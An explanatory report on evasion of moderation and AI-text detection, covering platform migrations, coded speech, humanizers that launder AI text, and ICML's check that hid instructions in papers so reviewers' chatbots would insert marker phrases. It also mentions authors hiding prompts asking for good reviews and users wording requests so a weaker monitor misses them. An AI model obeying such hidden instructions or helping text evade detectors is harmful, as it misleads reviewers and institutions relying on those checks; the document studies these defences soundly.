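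In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that each moved as a group from Reddit to its own website. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Each group already had a website or soon built one. The table covers the 120 days before and the 120 days after each move.

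| Community | Users on Reddit | Users on new site | Posts on Reddit | Posts on new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The r/The_Donald community lost about half of its users, and the r/Incels community lost about seven-eighths. About 78 fewer newcomers a day joined the r/The_Donald community, and about 215 fewer joined the r/Incels community.

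Just after the moves, daily posts dropped by 55% of the earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. Posting then grew again, and over the full 120 days the total was 10% lower than before for r/The_Donald and 15% higher for r/Incels. Some of the growth on the Trump site coincided with the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. The Reddit counts may be slightly low because the archive had problems on a few days.

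After the move, a small group wrote most of what a much larger one had written before, but its members hadn't become more active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 usernames from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels on the new sites. The r/The_Donald users typically posted about 40% less than they had on Reddit, and the r/Incels users about 30% less. These users had already been unusually active on Reddit, and less committed members had stayed behind.

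On the Trump site, posts about favourite targets such as Democrats became more hostile. The share that software rated as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about 42%, and then slowly declined. Among the Incels, that share did not change significantly. r/The_Donald lost much of its audience, but it isn't clear that total abuse fell. The study also can't show what happens when members scatter into private groups, which are much harder to observe.

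These results fit both common views of moderation, that people always find a way round it and that it works by making their lives harder. Which view is more accurate seems to depend mainly on how hard it is to adapt. Tag filters mostly changed how people wrote, because a new spelling takes seconds and anyone can copy it. A new forum needs a website, moderators and members willing to move, and most members didn't want to move.

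### How well language models read coded speech

Older filters match words against a list, so they miss each new code until someone adds it. A language model can work out an unfamiliar expression from its context. Firoozfar and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, a smaller social network. Coded language appeared in 44.8% of the posts, but the researchers had searched for such posts, so that share doesn't show how common they are. Older methods were right at most 68% of the time when tested on keywords they hadn't been trained on. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was right 78.5% of the time with a basic prompt and 84.3% when the prompt also described 11 general ways of hiding a meaning.

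Judging by the published figures, the longer prompt raised GPT-5.4's recall from about 60% to 77%, and its false positive rate from about 7% to 10%. If 1% of posts on a platform contained coded language, only about 7% of the posts the model flagged with the longer prompt would actually contain it. Many of those would be harmless, since the model was looking for coded language of any kind. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend using the model for a first screening and not for automatic removal.

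The models did worse on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "not coded". With the longer prompt it reached 70%, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 reached 81%. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), another test on Chinese reviews, no model was best on every measure, and the one that caught the most coded reviews also raised more false alarms.

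In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on toxic Chinese text with altered characters, and all of them had trouble with it. Giving models a few disguised examples to learn from didn't always solve the problem, because some then began to flag many normal sentences as toxic. Newer models may do better on all of these tests, but users will also have developed new codes by then.

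### What carries over to AI outputs

AI can now reword a paragraph in seconds, so disguising a text may take almost no effort. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, the effort of editing kept some writers honest.

The need to be understood limits algospeak, because a TikTok creator loses some viewers each time she disguises her meaning further. This limit matters much less for AI-written text. A student who hands in Claude's essay only has to hide where it came from, and she can keep rewording it while leaving it as clear as the original.

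A disguised request to a chatbot is closer to algospeak, because the chatbot has to understand it. If the chatbot can, a monitor of similar ability that sees the same conversation should often understand it too. The risk is greater when a company saves money by using a much weaker model as the monitor, since users can find wording that the chatbot understands but the monitor doesn't.

The Reddit bans are a poor guide to what happens when an AI company closes an account. Members of r/The_Donald lost half their community when they moved, but someone who uses a chatbot on their own can switch to another company's chatbot the same day without losing a community.

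## How do students, scholars and other writers respond to AI-text detectors?

Detectors rely on phrasing and other patterns in the text, so writers can try to edit those patterns out. Many companies now sell software that does this for them.

### What a detector measures

Many detectors start from perplexity, a measure of how well a language model can predict a text. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then

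perplexity = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If every word had a 1 in 10 chance, the text has a perplexity of 10. AI models tend to pick likely words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than a person's. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero measures both perplexity and how much the predictability varies across the text. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai instead train classifiers to tell human and AI writing apart.

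AI text isn't always worded more predictably than human text. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had recent models rewrite passages from US government agencies in deliberately stiff AI prose. Two perplexity-based detectors tended to rate the human originals as more AI-like than the rewrites.

### How well detectors catch plain and rewritten text

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 established authors wrote before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Epoch AI also tested the detectors on 297 passages that three leading AI models generated from short prompts, and no detector missed more than two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero in a smaller test.

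A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of around 0.6%. At that rate, a university that checks 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 60 of them.

The detectors did worse when the models imitated a particular author. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, each detector missed about a quarter of the passages or slightly more.

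Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, report that researchers had shown in 2023 that paraphrased AI text could get past the detectors of the time. Their own test started from 1,800 human texts and used four small AI models. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. The two best, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 91% and 94% of text that AI had written directly. They still caught 78% and 83% after the same model had reworded its own text, but only 31% and 15% when AI had reworded a person's text.

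Commercial detectors seem more sensitive to that kind of help. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash either polish 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015 or write new ones from the papers. They then put the results through a humanizer, a commercial service that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. This is a form of output laundering, or reprocessing AI output to hide its origin.

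| Version of the abstract | Share Pangram flagged | Share GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0% | 0% |
| Original with AI polish | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract by AI | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

On these figures, detectors are much more likely to flag an abstract that a scholar wrote and had AI polish than one that AI wrote and the scholar then put through a humanizer. Karr and colleagues treat the polishing as a stand-in for help that guidelines allow. The polishing was fairly heavy, though, because the prompt asked for improved prose that sounded more human.

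Writers who use AI only for light editing may be less likely to be flagged. NeurIPS (2026) had an AI model proofread or lightly copy-edit ten short passages from papers that predate ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of them. Ten passages are too few to rule out that Pangram occasionally flags such text by mistake.

Results for humanizers vary even more. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that a humanizer had little effect on Pangram's results, while its effect on other detectors varied by case. Wang, Zhu and Chen examined the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard that tests 11 humanizers against seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average estimate of the probability that a rewritten text was human ranged from 13% for one humanizer to 96% for another.

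The humanizer with the 13% score is the same brand that got nearly everything past Pangram and GPTZero in the study by Karr and colleagues. The leaderboard used different kinds of text and more detectors, and the makers of the humanizer or the detectors may have updated their software between the two tests. A test of one humanizer is therefore weak evidence of how others perform, or of how the same one will perform a few months later.

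Wang, Zhu and Chen also ran their own test, in which they set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. Four published detectors caught between 5% and 20% of the texts that a freely available humanizer had rewritten. A general-purpose AI model caught 57% when asked who had produced each text. These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance because the researchers set the thresholds on the same human texts they used for the test. At its ordinary threshold, the general-purpose model wrongly flagged 24% of the human texts.

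Humanizers also introduce mistakes. Twenty of the leaderboard's source texts contained numbers, names or quoted phrases that the researchers could check. Each of the 11 humanizers changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of those texts. Many of the changes were to phrases in quotation marks that nobody had said, which may be harmless. But ten of the humanizers changed or dropped a number or name in at least a fifth of the texts.

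A student who runs an essay through a humanizer may hand it in with a wrong date or a missing name. She can check the result against the original, but that takes some of the effort the humanizer was supposed to save. The humanizers that evaded detectors best weren't reliably less accurate than the others.

### How detector companies responded

Turnitin updated its detector in August 2025 to recognise text from the leading humanizers. Turnitin's product chief, Annie Chechitelli, said humanizers "leave a statistical trace that can be learned and detected" (Plagiarism Today, *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature*, 2025). She didn't say what share of rewritten text the update catches.

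Pangram's staff had taken a similar approach in *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), which examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that many detectors failed on their output. They then trained a detector to catch such text, and reported that it kept false positives low and still worked against a rewriting model they had trained to beat it. The company was testing its own technology, and Karr and colleagues measured the near-total misses later.

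Pangram says it has internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly but wrongly flag more human writing, so it doesn't release them. Outsiders can't check this, but the trade-off is plausible. Humanizers are designed to make text look human, so a detector that flags their style will probably also flag some people who write that way naturally.

Pangram also offers a tool that shows whether someone typed a Google document or pasted in large parts of it. A humanizer that only changes the wording doesn't hide a large paste.

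### How many students disguise AI text

The *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, 94% of whom had used AI for assessed work. A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it, and 17% had generated text and edited it with a digital tool. Some 12% had included AI text directly, up from 8% a year earlier and 3% the year before that.

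The survey didn't cover why students edited the text, so these figures include ordinary editing as well as evasion. A growing share of students paste AI text straight in, which suggests that many don't bother to disguise it, perhaps because their course allows it or they don't expect a check.

Some students know they are breaking a rule. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students 'believe AI-assisted work will go undetected'* reports on a YouGov survey in which 19% to 20% had used AI to create sections of graded work. Between 41% and 58% of students who had used AI to create graded work called it unacceptable, depending on the type of use. Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley reports on a study in which 26% of daily AI users said they had used AI to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users.

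These people have a reason to hide what they did, but none of these figures measures how many disguise their text. The number of humanizers on sale suggests demand, though their customers also include marketers and bloggers.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

Readers also try to spot AI text themselves. In March and April 2024, several studies identified words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal", and people began to treat them as signs of AI.

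*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers from 2018 to 2024 on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The words that the best-known study of ChatGPT's vocabulary had identified became more common after ChatGPT's release, then started to decline in April 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta think researchers still used AI but removed the words that would reveal it. "Significant" is an ordinary word that rarely makes anyone suspicious, and the paper that had identified it as one of ChatGPT's favourites got less attention.

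The pattern continued in 2025, but not for every word. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts from the publisher MDPI that contained each word.

| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| pivotal | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.3% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
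| enhance | 3.1% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

Jagadeesan and colleagues' model predicts a rise and then a fall in word use. Because word use changes for many reasons, they checked whether this pattern was unusual. They sampled 3,000 computer-science abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and divided the period from October 2014 into nine overlapping three-year windows, the last running from October 2022 to September 2025.

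In each window, they looked for words whose use had changed sharply between the first year and the second. If a word makes up a share *r* of all words in the first year, and the second year has *N* words in total, the chance that it appears exactly *k* times in the second year is

P(*k*) = C(*N*, *k*) · *r*ᵏ · (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* places out of *N*. They kept the 100 words with the lowest chance, had a language model sort them into words about style and words about the topic, and checked which had risen and then fallen over the three years. They repeated the whole process with five separate samples.

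Far more style words rose and then fell in the last window than in any of the eight before it, while the number of topic words that did so changed much less. Some words picked because they had just jumped are likely to fall later by chance, but this applies to all nine windows, so it can't explain why the last one stands out.

Authors were not necessarily hiding their AI use, because newer AI models may use these words less, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from several companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and found that newer models had dropped "delve" and "intricate". Word use in real abstracts also changed in line with the models' for words that few people associate with AI. For example, "together" became rarer in real abstracts and then more common again, which matches a difference between older and newer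 models.

Geng and Trotta argued that new models came too late to explain the fall, because "delve" started to decline in April 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. That is a fair argument against GPT-4o as the original cause, but other models appeared earlier that spring, and the timing doesn't explain why the decline continued. Some authors probably deleted the best-known words at first, and newer models that used those words less often then accounted for most of the later decline, but word counts alone can't show how much each contributed.

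AI use appears to have grown in at least some fields while scholars were using "delve" less. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates from a broader set of words that AI influenced 15.3% of abstracts in those fields in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. A journal that tracked only "delve" over that period could have concluded that AI use was falling.

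### Writers who did nothing wrong

People who write without AI can also be accused of using it. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes Ken Sahib, a multilingual student at Berkeley College in New York who got a zero on a summary of a reading.

Research from 2023 suggested that detectors were especially likely to misjudge people who weren't writing in their first language. It is unclear whether this is still true of the best detectors. The low false positive rates above come mostly from tests on well-known authors and published texts, and Karr and colleagues say they did not test multilingual writers as a group. The rates may be higher for first-year students writing in a second language.

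These students are also more likely to use AI to correct their English, and a detector might flag the corrected text even if it never flagged their own writing. In a YouGov poll of 2,373 UK students, 87% of international students used AI for their studies, compared with 69% of domestic students.

Karr and colleagues suggest that detectors may also penalise scholarly prose unfairly. Texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology but only 2% in chemistry. But it flagged none of the older abstracts, including those in theology, so the recent gap may largely reflect real AI use.

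How a school reads a detector's results can matter as much as which detector it uses. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both rarely labelled human-written essays "AI", but that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI and accepted less confident results.

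A second detector may also disagree with the first. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, and GPTZero classified 108 of them as human.

*Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 75% of students who used AI said they felt significant stress about being falsely flagged. Occasional users worried more than regular users about being accused of cheating. Studiosity, which paid for the poll, sells support services to students, so it has some interest in the result.

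Fear of an accusation also deters some people from using AI. In the survey by Stephenson and Armstrong, 42% of respondents said this fear made them less likely to use AI for their studies, down from 53% a year earlier.

Others change how they write. One student in that survey, who felt AI had made university worse, described "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays", even without using AI to write them. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention writers who edit out phrases that have come to sound like AI, and software that adds typing errors to make a text look more human. There are no good figures on how many honest writers change their work because of detection, but those who do spend time on edits that may make it worse and don't benefit readers.

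### Do rules about AI change what people do?

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, compared 5,114 leading journals, about 70% of which had an AI policy. They estimated the amount of AI text in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

However, most of these policies allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it (3,556 journals), and only 27 journals banned AI text. The study also had no dates for the policies, so it couldn't compare a journal before and after it introduced one, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers.

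Disclosure rates are a fairer test of these rules, and they are low. He and Bu could read 75,172 papers since 2023 in full, and only 76 of them disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% by early 2025, when, by their estimate, about 40 papers contained AI text for every one that disclosed it. About two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with an AI policy, roughly the share expected if the policies made no difference. Schilke and Reimann found that people who admit to using AI are trusted less, so it is unsurprising that researchers don't disclose it when nobody checks.

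For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose AI use and made them responsible for any false claims. After complaints about AI-written submissions, it announced that it would use detectors to pick out suspicious papers and reviews. Senior reviewers would then check them, and the conference would act against a paper only if they found concrete evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist. It could reject offenders' papers without review, including those of reviewers who had posted careless reviews.

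Rewording gives an author little protection under this system, because a made-up reference is still made up after a humanizer rewrites the text. The best way to avoid punishment is to check the references, which is what the conference wants people to do. The system's weakness is that someone who has AI write a whole paper and then checks it carefully will probably get away with not disclosing it.

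For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and required authors to confirm that they had complied. It then screened all submissions with Pangram, rejected 178 (18.4%) and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule. Twenty-two of the rejected papers had Pangram scores that would otherwise have been too low for rejection, but their authors had declared that they didn't use AI or had declared nothing.

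Despite the rule, the share of position papers in which Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026. The share also rose in another NeurIPS track with a different AI policy, from 0.8% to 9.3%, so AI writing was spreading anyway, and the rise in position papers might have been larger without the rule. Authors may also have doubted that the conference would enforce it.

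Authors who appealed had to show that AI had added no new substance and provide a version history with the text before AI edited it, the text just afterwards and the final version. An honest author who kept her drafts can do this easily, but one who writes offline and saves over the same file may have nothing to show. NeurIPS expects such records to become normal, so people may start keeping them as a precaution.

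Future authors will know that NeurIPS enforces its rule, so we should learn more from their behaviour. In their survey of AI in scientific publishing, Wang and colleagues note that researchers have rarely directly observed how people adapt after a policy takes effect. ICML, another machine-learning conference, observed reviewers' behaviour more directly when it hid instructions in papers to catch those who used AI.

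## What did a hidden check catch after reviewers had been told about it?

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires every paper, with few exceptions, to have an author who reviews other submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026). For its July 2026 meeting, ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers to catch those who broke a ban on AI. Reviewers found the instructions and discussed them online, but the check still caught 506 people.

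### The rule and the check

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned it, apart from incidental use in tools such as spellcheckers. Policy B let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers.

Reviewers also stated which policy they preferred. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), reports that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds that 486 reviewers who joined late had to follow the ban. ICML had warned that it might reject the papers of reviewers who broke their policy, but the policy didn't mention hidden text.

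For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. The instruction was invisible to someone reading the PDF normally. A reviewer who gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would usually submit both phrases. In tests shortly before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

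The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. The organisers removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers, which belonged to 398 of the reviewers. The other 108 weren't the designated reviewer for any active submission. ICML also dropped 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because the check had flagged more than half of each one's reviews.

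A flag is strong evidence that a language model processed the paper and that some of its output ended up in the review. It doesn't show that the model wrote the whole review.

### Why a chance match is so unlikely

The 170,000 phrases can form about 14 billion pairs (170,000² ÷ 2, because order doesn't matter), so the chance that the organisers drew any particular pair for a paper was about 1 in 14 billion.

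A review can contain several phrases from the list by coincidence, though. If it contains eight, it contains 28 pairs, and any of them could be the pair for that paper. If all 53,000 reviews were like this, the chance of even one false match would be at most

53,000 × 28 / 14.45 billion ≈ 0.0001.

Eight is only an assumption, but it gives the figure ICML reported as its family-wise error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review in the batch. If 0.0001 were the false positive rate for each review, ICML could expect about five wrong flags. With only one phrase per paper, the same assumption would give two or three.

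This guarantee covers only phrases that appear in a review by coincidence. A reviewer might also mention the phrases because they noticed the hidden text, so a person checked every flagged review. The guarantee doesn't depend on what human writing usually looks like, which is a big advantage over ordinary AI-text detectors.

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of them, Nihar Shah, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. They tested three kinds of marker: a set opening, a rare technical term, and a made-up citation with a random surname and year. The citation worked best, appearing in 98.6% of AI reviews when the instruction to include it was hidden as invisible text at the end of the paper. When another model reworded the review, the citation survived at least 94% of the time, but the set opening never survived.

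When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for hidden text, it noticed the citation instruction in only 19% of papers, and sometimes followed the instruction anyway. The method worked much less often when they moved the instruction to an earlier page. In two small tests with different markers, it worked 46% and 21% of the time. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

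Rao and colleagues also needed an alternative to the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of error equally among the reviews. Keeping the total risk for 10,000 reviews below 5% would limit the risk for each review to 1 in 200,000. But there were only 109,989 possible citations, so even the most convincing match would fail that standard and the test could never flag anyone.

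To limit false flags, the method counts every appearance of any possible marker across the whole batch. If there are *M* appearances and *W* possible markers, the chance of even one false flag is at most *M*/*W*. The 10,022 reviews from the 2021 ICLR conference contained about 320 matches with the citation list's 109,989 possible markers, so the limit was about 0.3%. If the limit is too high, the method leaves out some markers or reviews until the limit is low enough. With this control, the test wrongly flagged none of those reviews and none of 28,028 more from 2024.

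### Why people fell for a check they could have read about

Agarwal and colleagues say the check was easy to get around and was publicly known for almost the entire review period. By mid-February, a Policy A reviewer had reported on Reddit that every paper they had to review contained hidden instructions, and guessed that the conference had put them there.

Many of the reviewers it caught may not have heard about the check. ICML had nearly 18,000 reviewers, and a Reddit post reaches only some of them. Others may have known about it but thought they were unlikely to get caught or punished. Some may have uploaded papers out of habit, especially close to a deadline. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline AI use often blamed their workload or said the limits were unclear. Nearly 10% of reviewers said they weren't sure which policy they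 had been under, although the survey took place two months later and ICML had shown a reminder on every assigned paper.

Policy A reviewers wrote about five reviews each. If the check worked 80% of the time, someone who pasted AI output into all five would normally be flagged for most of them. But about nine in ten of the flagged reviewers had flags on half of their reviews or fewer. Most of them probably used AI for only some reviews, or edited some enough to remove the phrases. Using AI for only some reviews fits a reviewer who ran out of time better than one who always leaves the work to a chatbot.

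Submission times could help separate these explanations. If flags became much rarer after the Reddit post, many of the earlier offenders probably hadn't known about the check. However, people who submit late may be under more pressure to use AI.

It would be more convincing to run an experiment in which ICML told a random half of its reviewers about the hidden text. If the check flagged them as often as the others, ignorance of the check would be a poor explanation for why reviewers were caught. ICML could also vary how prominently it warned reviewers about the penalty. A more prominent warning should affect those who had judged the risk to be low more than those acting out of habit. Asking the flagged reviewers why they did it might also help, but Kim and colleagues excluded them from the survey.

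### Why the true number is higher

The check could miss a reviewer whose model ignored the instruction, or who removed the phrases while editing. It also could not catch someone who asked a chatbot to polish their own notes without giving it the paper. Kim and colleagues provide two other measures of AI use.

| Measure | Policy A (no AI) | Policy B (limited AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the hidden check | 1.5% | 2.9% |
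| Surveyed reviewers who said they used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 48.2% | 35.4% |

The 506 flagged reviewers were between 4% and 5% of everyone under Policy A, while 22.5% of survey respondents admitted using AI despite the ban. Neither figure is the true rate. Only a small share of reviewers answered the survey, the conference's top-rated reviewers were overrepresented, and some respondents may not have admitted using AI. Pangram's figure suggests that AI use was even more common, but the detector can make mistakes and doesn't show how a reviewer used AI.

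The 80% success rate comes from tests in which a model read the paper. Nobody knows what share of the forbidden use took that form, or how many reviewers avoided the check because they had read about it. Correcting the 1.5% for the success rate, which gives about 1.9%, is therefore not a sound way to estimate the share of reviews affected by AI use.

The Pangram figures in the table come from reviewers who were willing to accept either policy and were then randomly assigned one by ICML. The difference of about 13 percentage points is therefore good evidence that the ban changed behaviour. Some of the difference could come from reviewers hiding their AI use better, but many did obey the ban. Among surveyed reviewers who hadn't used AI, 61.7% gave the policy as a reason.

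### Objections to the trap

Sören Auer, a computer scientist who found similar hidden text while reviewing for NeurIPS, wrote on LinkedIn that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes his post and a defence by Shah, who said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the approach because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without any effort. This is Shah's impression, and he ran the check, but several people in the survey by Kim and colleagues also praised it.

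Conferences also punish authors for hiding instructions in papers. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected for this, and notes that ICML explicitly bans the practice. Some authors' hidden prompts have appeared in published papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026).

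ICML's instruction isn't morally equivalent to these authors', because it asked for two harmless phrases while they wanted a better review. But a reviewer who finds hidden text can't easily tell who put it there. Auer initially rejected a paper because he blamed its authors for the hidden text, and changed his mind only after he found similar text in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but that doesn't help an author whose reviewer never asked. The tiny family-wise error rate doesn't account for authors being wrongly blamed in this way.

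Others object to the penalty because rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* said the decision would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and lead them to avoid policies that ban AI. The consequences could also go beyond one paper, since ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says ICML may give other conferences and journals the names of people who break its rules.

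The organisers' main defence is that these reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use AI. They also say they weren't judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews. Some of the reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

It is less clear how much harm the AI use did. Kim and colleagues randomly moved some papers from Policy B to Policy A, and ICML accepted 27.0% of those and 26.5% of the rest. This doesn't show that AI-written reviews are harmless, because reviewers under both policies used AI and Policy B didn't allow AI-written reviews. ICML also wanted to protect authors who didn't want their papers put into a chatbot, and doing so goes against their wishes even if the decision on the paper is fair.

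### Did the next check catch fewer people?

NeurIPS used hidden instructions in its own 2026 review process, after Shah had shared the method. Its rule was different, and let reviewers use chatbots for background research but not upload the papers. Reviewers again noticed the hidden text, and the organisers said they couldn't discuss the method in detail without making it less effective.

A person might easily write the phrases that The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also identical across papers, NeurIPS couldn't rely on the random draw of phrases that made false matches so unlikely at ICML.

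The Transmitter's report, from the week before ICML met in July, doesn't say how many people were caught at NeurIPS, so it can't show whether catches fell. Even a lower count would be hard to interpret, because the rule was different and newer models may be better at ignoring hidden instructions. Some people in the ICML survey called the check "already obsolete", both because newer models might ignore the instructions and because reviewers could work around the check.

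Wang and colleagues found the same gap across the 230 sources in their survey of AI in scientific publishing. Many experiments show that people could get around a safeguard, but studies rarely follow one venue to see how participants respond to a new safeguard and how the venue then adjusts. They call for studies that do this and also track the false accusations and extra work that result.

ICML could run such a study next year by repeating the hidden check, the anonymous survey and the Pangram sample under the same rules and comparing the results with this year's. If flags fell but the other two measures still showed as much AI use, reviewers would probably have learned to avoid the check. A fall on all three measures would suggest deterrence. If many more reviewers chose Policy B, that would support the critic's prediction of displacement.

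## How does a watermark in AI text work, and how much editing does it survive?

ICML could almost rule out false matches because it chose its hidden phrases at random. A text watermark applies the same idea to ordinary word choices. The AI provider uses a secret key to steer many of these choices, so there is no hidden instruction for a user to find or telltale phrase to delete.

### How a secret key picks words

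A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The choice usually makes little difference.

*Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes a November 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to hide a pattern in a language model's word choices. The software chooses words using numbers from a cryptographic function with a secret key. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recalculate them and check whether the words in a text fit them.

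Google DeepMind built on this idea in SynthID-Text, and Claude's watermark is a version of that method. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The software uses the key and the last four tokens to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. In the simplest version, it then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. The full method is a knockout tournament between more candidates, with fresh scores in each round, and the researchers generally used 30 rounds.

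The detector computes a score for each token in the text and averages the scores. The average should be higher than chance if the text is watermarked. Detection requires the key but not the language model, so it takes little compute.

Suppose there is only one round and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time the software draws the same word twice, and that word has a 50% chance of scoring 1. Otherwise it draws both words, and the winner scores 1 unless both have a 0, which makes the chance 75%. Overall, the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases. If *c* is the chance of drawing the same word twice, then

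chance that the chosen word scores 1 = 0.5*c* + 0.75(1 − *c*) = 0.75 − 0.25*c*.

If the model gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%, *c* is 0.82 and the result is only 54.5%. If only one word is possible, *c* is 1 and the result is 50%, the same as in unmarked text. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's most famous work, where "Mathematica" has to follow "Principia".

Factual passages and code therefore carry little of the watermark. Text that a person wrote and AI only proofread also carries little, because the person chose nearly all the words. A short text contains too few word choices for the detector to distinguish a pattern from chance. More advanced models may also leave weaker watermarks because, as Dathathri and colleagues note, they tend to be more certain of the next word.

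The key doesn't make Claude choose "grey" more often in general, because the scores change with the preceding words. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* explains that a word with a 70% chance without the watermark still comes up about 70% of the time with it. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini with and without a watermark, and found no significant difference in how often users gave them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

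404 Media objected that a writer may care about the subtle difference between two such words. That is true, but the software would also choose between them at random without a watermark, so the objection applies more to AI writing in general than to the watermark.

### Why length can make up for editing

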